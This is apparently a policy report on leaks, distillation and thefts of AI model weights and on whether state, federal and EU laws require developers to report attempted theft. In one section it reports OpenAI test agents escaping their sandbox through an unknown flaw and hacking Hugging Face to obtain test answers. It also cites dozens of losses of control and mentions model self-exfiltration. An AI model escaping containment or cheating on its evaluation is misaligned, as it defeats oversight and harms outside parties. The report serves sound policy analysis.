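It is hard to tell which of RAND's levels developers have reached. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses the levels to recommend security for models with certain dangerous capabilities, not to describe the company's present security. Anthropic uses its own scale. In May 2025 it began applying a standard called ASL-3 to its newest model, with more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data. The standard was aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing, and Anthropic's policy left out the most sophisticated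 insiders. ASL-3 does not correspond to RAND's level 3, which does cover insiders. No regulator had approved either company's document.

### Two leaks through trusted recipients

RAND counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and neither leak required a break-in.

The first was LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online for anyone to download. The second was a strong model from the French company Mistral. An unknown user posted its weights online in January 2024, and a few days later Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked them. RAND presumably says "arguably" because the leaked model was a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

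Both companies had deliberately given the weights to outsiders, so even perfect security on their own networks would not have prevented the leaks. The leaks became known immediately because the leakers published the files, whereas a thief who wanted an advantage over competitors would have kept them private.

### Taking a model's abilities without its weights

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release. Anthropic was offering Mythos only to selected companies because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

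One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group found the model using that person's credentials and details from a data breach at another company. The Next Web describes the last step as an educated guess at the model's web address, based on how Anthropic named its other models. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. A source told Bloomberg that the group could also reach other unreleased models.

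Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights, although some headlines used the word "leaked". The group could use Mythos only through Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could end the access. But a few hours of access may be enough for someone who wants a model's help with an attack.

In distillation, a company sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could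 easily exceed.

People disagree about whether distillation is theft. The developer's systems work as intended, the weights stay in place, and the company doing the copying may have paid for every answer. Critics also point out that AI developers trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. But Anthropic's terms forbid distillation, and a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names presumably knows that. The copy is usually worse than the original, and the company making it still has to supply its own computing power and engineers, while someone who steals weights needs far less of either.

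For reporting purposes, distillation differs from an intrusion because it has no obvious moment of discovery. Each question may look ordinary, and the developer recognises a campaign only after connecting many accounts. RAND's study covers "mimicry" of weights but not the misuse of legitimate access to a model, so its framework only partly applies here.

### Two cases involving employees

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four charges of stealing trade secrets in March 2024. According to the indictment, Ding moved more than 500 confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with two Chinese technology companies. The files described the chips, software and data centres that Google uses to train AI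 models, but did not contain weights. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, and in January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on both sets of charges.

The copying began in May 2022 and went on for about a year without Google noticing. According to the indictment, Google noticed a later upload in December 2023 and asked Ding about it. He replied that the files were a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted them. At the end of that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched its records of his activity and discovered the earlier copying. The indictment also says that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work when he was in China.

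Google therefore had the evidence in its own records for more than a year, but had no reason to look at it. When Google did ask, the person with the strongest motive to give an innocent explanation gave one. The licensee faces the same difficulty with the contractor's forgotten pistol, but has only four hours to resolve it.

The second case is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a recording device while sweeping a San Francisco conference room where executives discussed confidential research and plans. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the device was plugged into the back of a television and that OpenAI then called the FBI. The company believes someone installed it about two days before it was found. On 9 October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, and OpenAI dismissed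 him the same day.

The engineer is charged with "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept conversations, so prosecutors do not have to show that it recorded anything useful. The wording of the charge comes from the Justice Department's announcement, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty in November and faces up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

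It is much less certain whether a foreign government was involved. Prosecutors say that the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets home for the engineer's wife and child, and that a member of the Saudi military later booked them another flight. The defence says the service member is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. The FBI has explored an espionage case, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). But a judge granted the engineer $1 million bail in late November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

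OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. When the case became public, neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence that any recordings had leaked. This does not rule out a leak. OpenAI told Forlini that the device could transfer data in a way designed to evade monitoring, and its contents were encrypted.

Prosecutors also allege that the engineer went back to the room on 5 October, five days after the discovery, and looked behind the television. Forlini treats this as a continuing failure of security. The investigation may partly explain it, since OpenAI was coordinating the timing of his dismissal with the FBI. OpenAI says it restricted his access and put him on leave before the arrest, but it has not said publicly when each restriction began.

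### Intruders in the company's other systems

In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

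That belief may have been correct, but OpenAI judged the intruder's identity and motive on its own, and hackers working for governments often pose as private ones. Its reason for not telling the public concerned customers' data, which the hacker had not taken.

The 2026 entry into Anthropic's systems was a test, not an attempted theft. Cathedral, a security start-up, notified Anthropic that the start-up's AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, personnel and IT. Chowdhary (2026) writes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the test was part of a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages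 about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of systems, but said they had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Each company has something to gain from its version, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data.

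The companies agree that the agents got in through ordinary business software. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged "some of" the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it cut off the access the same day. The wording suggests that the monitoring missed the rest, or at least that Anthropic recognised it only later. Anthropic also told The Washington Post that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). Neither company has publicly named the software or the flaws. That is sensible while the flaws might still be exploitable, but it means other developers can't tell from the public accounts whether they have the same problem.

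Cathedral's test was not the only one. A month earlier, an "ethical hack" of OpenAI had exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts, Yildirim reports.

### How the cases became known

The table shows who first made each case public and how long that took.

| Case | What the person or group obtained | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google files (Ding) | Over 500 confidential files, no weights | Prosecutors | 22 months after the copying began |
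| OpenAI messaging | Staff discussions of technology, no weights | The New York Times | More than a year |
| Meta's LLaMA | Weights | The person who posted them | None |
| Mistral's older model | Compressed weights | The person who posted them | None |
| Distillation of Claude | Millions of answers, no weights | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Mythos | Use of the model, apparently no weights | Bloomberg | Unclear |
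| Recording device at OpenAI | Possibly conversations, no sign of weights | Prosecutors | 13 days after discovery |
| Cathedral's test at Anthropic | Staff data and messages, no weights | The Washington Post | Unclear |

No AI-specific law is publicly known to have prompted any of these disclosures, and California's duty to report critical safety incidents began only in January 2026. Among the developers in the table, only Anthropic was the first to report an incident, in the distillation case, and it used that case to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Companies sometimes disclose attacks without such a motive. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced a cyberattack on its systems, which OpenAI later traced to its own models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

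These cases are a biased sample. Prosecutors bring a case when they have a suspect they can arrest, which skews the sample towards employees living in the United States and away from hackers abroad. Security start-ups publicise successful tests because it helps them find customers. Journalists depend on insiders who are willing to talk. A foreign intelligence agency that had copied a model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice it.

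The apparent lack of confirmed break-ins is therefore weak evidence that spies have not stolen model weights. It is somewhat stronger evidence that criminals and activists have not, because they would probably try to sell the weights or post them online. A developer has some chance of identifying a copy that becomes public. Mistral's leaked model, for example, carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a company recognise its own work.

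Failed attempts are almost entirely missing from the public record. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into its software directly and failed. The public knows about that attempt only because the same researchers then found another way in. If people had spent several days trying to get through the fence at a nuclear plant, the plant would have called the NRC whether or not they got in.

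## Does any law require an AI developer to report an attempted theft of weights?

As of early December 2026, no US law in force clearly requires an AI developer to report an attempt to steal its weights. California's law requires a report of a successful theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result, and the laws that take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027 have the same condition. The European Union comes closer, with a code of practice that gives developers five days to report the exfiltration of weights. A bill in the US House of Representatives would explicitly cover attempted theft, but Congress has not passed it.

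### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a "frontier model" or started to. That means a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

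- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain kinds of incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

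A theft of weights does not injure anyone by itself, so it becomes reportable only if someone uses the copy to do harm, perhaps months later, and the developer discovers the connection. If a criminal used a stolen model to help make a poison, the developer might read about the victims without learning that its model was involved. The state would get no warning between the theft and the harm, when it could still act.

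A separate deadline gives the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, when a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". But under the entry on weights, a theft isn't a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt. A developer that knew a terrorist group had just copied its weights could therefore argue that neither deadline applied.

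The answer might be different if the thief were an AI system. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a frontier model, acting without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or theft that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Intangible property counts, and a leading model's weights may well be worth that much. But copying leaves the developer with the original, so a court might not find a loss, and the law excludes any fall in the value of the company's shares.

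Under SB 53, a "large" frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly, so a theft of weights also counts if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition helps determine which employees the law protects but does not affect what the company must report. Still, the legislators had broader wording available and did not use it for the reporting duty.

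SB 53 also doesn't require a report about a weakened safeguard. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, and failing to follow it is a violation with the same maximum penalty. A company that left its weights unprotected for a month might have broken the law, but it would have no duty to tell the state.

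New York's RAISE Act has the same four categories, with the same injury condition for weights, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). Its deadline is much shorter, since the Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe one has. Legislators had to fight for these terms because Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only confirmed incidents, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) recounts. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

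Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as the New York law, and its definition of catastrophic risk is almost identical to those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same injury condition for weights. Under that version, developers must report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred. The bill was signed on 6 July 2026 and has the same maximum penalties as the New York law, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

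The "reasonable belief" standard resembles the NRC's "reason to believe" test for attempted theft, but it is much less useful for stolen weights, because a developer in New York will have to report only if it reasonably believes both that someone accessed its weights and that a person was killed or injured as a result. The shorter deadline doesn't help if the event that starts it comes long after the theft.

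All three states also require little detail in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries. California must produce its first summary from 1 January 2027, New York a year later, and Illinois a year after that. If California's summary shows no incidents involving weights, there may have been no thefts, or there may have been several that injured nobody. The ten years without a notification under the NRC's cyber rule are just as hard to interpret.

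By the same January date, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model" and the two classes of developer. The required review does not include the definition of "critical safety incident".

### The wider duty that New York dropped

New York nearly had a much stronger rule. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act, bill S. 6953-A, would have required large developers to disclose "safety incidents" within 72 hours. These included the theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release or escape of a frontier model's weights, and unauthorised access to them. Developers would have had to disclose such an incident if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody was hurt. The draft defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also allowed penalties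 of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The draft did not mention attempted theft, but two other entries would have covered some attempts. One was the "critical failure" of any technical or administrative control, which could have made it reportable if an intruder got past the controls around the weights and then gave up. The other was unauthorised use of a frontier model, which would probably have covered the Discord group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos without obtaining the weights. In both cases the developer would still have had to decide whether the event was evidence of a higher risk of mass harm, and a company that did not want to report could have found reasons to doubt that it was.

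An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a very similar list and the same 72-hour deadline. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Legislators in both states therefore considered requiring developers to report stolen weights even when the theft caused no injury, but neither state's final law requires it.

New York's wider definition was still in the version of the law that Hochul signed in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. A copy published by Counsel Stack marks that version as effective from 19 March 2026. The amending law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, then replaced the whole article with one modelled on California's. The replacement was on the state senate's website by 3 April, so the wider duty was in force for about two weeks at most, if at all.

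One argument for the narrower version is that an injury is easier to establish than an "increased risk of critical harm", so companies and courts have a clearer rule to apply. Another is that SB 53's findings mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies. But a rule based on whether somebody copied the weights would also be clear. That question is at least as definite as whether the copy later contributed to an injury, and the developer is far better placed to answer it.

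### What the Hugging Face breach revealed

The state definitions were first seriously tested in July 2026, in a case that involved no theft of weights. On 16 July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the incident and explains why the law may not have required OpenAI to report it.

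OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. Researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Apparently without being instructed to, the agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get onto the internet, and hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

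Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm to people or enormous damage, and the breach caused neither. That leaves the category for deceptive models, which has several conditions that an event must meet together. Arnold and Llerena take them in turn:

- The agents may have deceived OpenAI by using stolen answers, but they may also simply have used every means available to complete the task. Public accounts did not establish whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
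- The breach took place during an evaluation, but probably not one "designed to elicit" this behaviour, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
- It is hardest to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements, and a break-in with limited financial harm is a long way from mass casualties.

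Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably did not apply. Their main objection is that a developer would need to know a great deal about an incident before it could tell whether to report it, even though the report is meant to produce that knowledge. They recommend that events of the highest concern, "like model theft or loss of control", be reportable even if they cause no harm. They would reserve narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures, because sending a date and a short description takes a company little effort.

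Their argument is stronger for stolen weights than for the breach itself. OpenAI could contain its agents, and Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it. After a theft of weights, the developer may be the only party apart from the thief that knows about it, and it can't get the copy back. Hugging Face's announcement also gave outsiders something to ask OpenAI about, but when weights are stolen there may be no second company to announce it.

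The case has already changed some positions. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. The request weakens the argument that a broader duty would be too burdensome, though a company of OpenAI's size can meet such a duty more easily than a smaller rival. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers the omission a mistake.

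Without a clear reporting duty, California has used its general powers to find out more. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) describes how the attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. On 16 November the state sued the company under its law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state as saying that what OpenAI did hand over included "self-serving blog posts". No court has yet tested these allegations. But the state was plainly not learning how many incidents there were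 from incident reports, since it had to subpoena OpenAI and then sue to find out.

### The European duty

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

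Like the American state laws, the Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm may be indirect, and a provider could reasonably regard the theft of weights as harm to property, but the definition doesn't settle whether it counts.

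The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more explicit. Its chapter on safety and security sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The prefix covers a model that copies itself out. Signatories must report such a breach within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Stolen weights must therefore be reported sooner than a death, presumably because the authorities can still do something about a stolen model. Signatories must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

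The code does not name attempted theft. The same entry mentions cyberattacks, so a signatory might have to report an intrusion that came close to the weights without reaching them. But the intrusion would have to count as a serious breach, and a company whose defences held could fairly say that there was no breach. The code sets no separate deadline for reporting a safeguard that failed without anyone exploiting it.

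Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign is still bound by the duty in the Act and has to show the Commission by other means that it complies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines. A company that did not sign could argue that a theft without visible harm is not a serious incident under the Act's definition.

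The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

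### Two bills in the House

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would remove the injury condition. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. Its definition of a critical safety incident follows the state laws closely, but the entry on weights covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" without requiring an injury. The entry on loss of control has no injury condition either, so a case like the Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

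The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Because a theft would count as an incident before it hurt anyone, the 24-hour duty could apply before any harm occurred. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately.

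The bill does not mention attempts, but many failed thefts would still count as "unauthorized access". The term would cover an intruder who reached the server that holds the weights but was cut off before copying them. It would not cover one who got into the company's network but never reached that server. The NRC's cyber rule makes a similar distinction between critical computers and others, but it also requires reports of apparent planning for an attack, which the FRONTIER Act does not.

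The Discord group that used Mythos would be a harder case, because it had access to the model but apparently not to the weights. Anthropic could probably have read the bill's wording as not requiring it to report the episode.

The government could also learn of weakened safeguards, but more slowly. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. At least every six months, the organization would simultaneously send the Under Secretary and the developer a report listing any failure or material weakness it had found. This is closer to an inspection than to event reporting. An unlocked server that the company found and fixed in March might appear in a report in August, or not at all if the verifier never learned of it.

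The bill would also override state law and bar states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. For stolen weights, one stronger federal duty would replace three weak state ones. But states could not later require developers to report attempted thefts.

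The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is the only one of these texts that names attempted theft. Its sponsor is Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and the text dates from June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers unauthorised access to weights, their theft, and attempted theft that the developer "reasonably assesses had a credible prospect of obtaining" (the phrase lacks an object, but presumably means the weights). It also covers evidence that someone has exfiltrated or compromised weights, and a model's own attempts to copy weights out. A developer would have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that a reportable event had taken place.

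The "credible prospect" test would exclude the constant automated probing that every large company faces. It also leaves the decision to the developer, which has to estimate how close a thief came, often from incomplete logs. The NRC no longer asks licensees to make a similar judgement about physical threats. Seven days allow much more time to investigate than the NRC's one-hour deadline, but the developer would still have an interest in concluding that its defences were never in danger.

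Another entry would require a developer to report near misses, meaning events that were "reasonably likely to occur" and would have posed a serious risk, but were prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards. The bill's examples are the conduct of a third party, a user's lack of ability or intent, and "other fortuity". Suppose a contractor downloads a full set of weights to a laptop by mistake, loses the laptop on a train and gets it back from an honest passenger. The company would probably have to report the incident, because its controls did nothing to prevent a theft.

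This entry comes closest to the NRC's duty to report an uncompensated weakness. If a company left its weights unsecured and nobody stole them, only luck prevented the theft. Unlike the nuclear rule, the bill requires the harm to have been "reasonably likely". A nuclear licensee whose guard arrives late at a broken detector must call the NRC even if an intrusion was unlikely.

Moran's bill would require more detail than the state laws do, including the suspected attacker, the method of attack and any safeguard that failed. The maximum penalty would be $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. The government generally could not use a report to take action against the company that sent it. Before the duty began, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers it covered.

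Both bills will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

### Cyber rules that apply to companies in general

AI developers are also subject to laws that were not written with AI in mind. The most familiar are state data breach laws, but these are of little use here because they protect personal information, and model weights are not personal information. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not publicizing the 2023 intrusion into its messaging system: no customer information had been stolen.

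The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is more likely to apply. It gives companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rule that CISA proposed in April 2024 would cover most companies in these sectors except small ones, so it would probably cover a leading AI developer. Its definition of a substantial cyber incident includes a "substantial loss of confidentiality", which fits stolen weights well.

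An attempted theft is not in itself reportable under CIRCIA, because Congress excluded any event that "imminently, but not actually" jeopardises information or the systems that hold it. The exclusion covers an intruder whom the defences kept out of the network. An intruder who broke into the network but never reached the weights might still have caused a reportable incident, though the report would be about the network breach.

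Companies do not have to report under CIRCIA until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed the original deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. The rule's final wording will determine who must report and what counts as a substantial incident.

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the US must also disclose material cybersecurity incidents to their investors within four business days, under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, but the company may not delay that decision unreasonably. The attorney general can postpone the disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety.

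The theft of a flagship model's weights would probably be material for a company that depends on the model, but it might not be for a conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising or online shopping. A failed attempt would rarely be material for either. The rule is also meant to inform the market, and it gives no private warning to other developers or the government. A privately held developer does not have to make these disclosures.

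### What the White House asked for in October 2026

The federal government has asked for reports without passing a law. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on advanced AI, which Trump has called "morally binding". In October, the task force that followed, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report any "rogue behavior" by their products and correct it immediately. It did so because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

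The task force's leaders also warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but did not specify a number of hours. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The task force has 120 days from that meeting, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

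The October demand concerns rogue behaviour by models, so it would not obviously cover an attempted theft by an outsider. The planned reporting system might cover one. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a channel for developers to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues". Those warnings could include failed attacks, though nothing yet requires companies to use the channel.

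The same round of federal steps includes guidance on incidents and near misses from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Such guidance is voluntary, so ignoring it does not by itself break a reporting law.

On 3 December, the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. One is that companies hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord remains non-binding. Political pressure may still lead companies that want good relations with the government to make some reports, but a legal duty is most needed for companies that would rather stay silent.

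### One intrusion, several answers

The table compares the laws and proposals. "Access" means that someone without permission reached the weights, whether or not they copied them.

| Law or proposal | Failed attempt | Access | Completed theft | Weakened safeguard | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | No | 15 days | In force |
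| New York RAISE Act | No | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | No | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | No | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act with its code | Not named | If it is a serious breach | Yes, for signatories | No | 5 days | Enforceable since August 2026 |
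| FRONTIER Act | No | Yes | Yes | Only through verifiers' reports | 72 hours | House bill |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | If it had a credible prospect | Yes | Yes | If only luck prevented a likely, serious incident | 7 days | House bill |
| CIRCIA | No | If substantial | Probably | No | 72 hours | Depends on a final rule |
| Securities disclosure | Rarely | If material | If material | No | 4 business days after the company finds it material | In force for public companies |

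Suppose an intruder logs in with an engineer's stolen password, reaches the server that holds a frontier model's weights and starts copying them. Monitoring software cuts the connection after 1% of the file has been copied. Nobody is hurt, and 1% of the weights is useless on its own.

The developer would have nothing to report under any of the three state laws. A signatory of the European code would have to decide whether a partial copy was a serious breach, and would be wise to report it within five days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have 72 hours to report, because the intruder had access. Moran's bill defines weights as enough of the numbers to reproduce or run the model, so taking 1% of them would not count as theft of weights. It would be strong evidence of an attempted theft, and the developer would have seven days to report the attempt.

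If a second login check had stopped the same intruder just short of the server, the FRONTIER Act would no longer apply. Moran's bill might, but the company could argue that the check was there to stop such intruders and that this one never had a credible prospect of success. If guards at a nuclear plant stop someone with a stolen badge at the door of a vital area, the licensee must report it by phone within four hours and does not have to estimate the person's chances.

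Finally, suppose there is no intruder, but an engineer notices that the second login check has been off for three weeks and that the logs for that time are incomplete. Only the near-miss entry in Moran's bill could apply, and only if a theft had been "reasonably likely" during those weeks, which the developer may be unable to determine. The NRC's eight-hour rule for a failed safeguard depends instead on how soon the licensee put a working substitute in place, which the licensee can look up.

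## Which attempts and security failures at AI developers would be worth reporting?

If AI developers had to report every automated probe of their networks, the agency would get millions of reports a year and would probably overlook the few that mattered.

US power companies raised this objection when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, proposed that they report attempted cyberattacks as well as successful ones. FERC's final rule, *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), summarises their comments. The transmission company ITC said it regularly faced phishing emails, malware and attempts on its firewalls, which had a "miniscule chance of success". EnergySec, an industry security group, added that most failed logins are harmless and that "attempted compromise" is too subjective to define.

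FERC kept the duty but limited it to attempts on the "electronic security perimeter" that power companies must already draw around the networks that run important parts of the grid. The duty also covers attempts on the devices that guard this perimeter, such as firewalls and login servers. These devices should be separate from the ordinary office network, so they should receive far less hostile traffic. The NRC similarly requires a call about someone climbing the inner fence but not about a hunter in the surrounding woods.

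### The flood that never came

FERC acted because companies had reported no incidents in 2015 or 2016 under the previous rule, which required a report only if an attack had compromised or disrupted a task that kept the grid reliable. Yet in 2016 the Department of Energy's separate reporting form recorded four actual or suspected cyberattacks, and a federal response team dealt with 59 incidents in the energy sector, which includes oil and gas.

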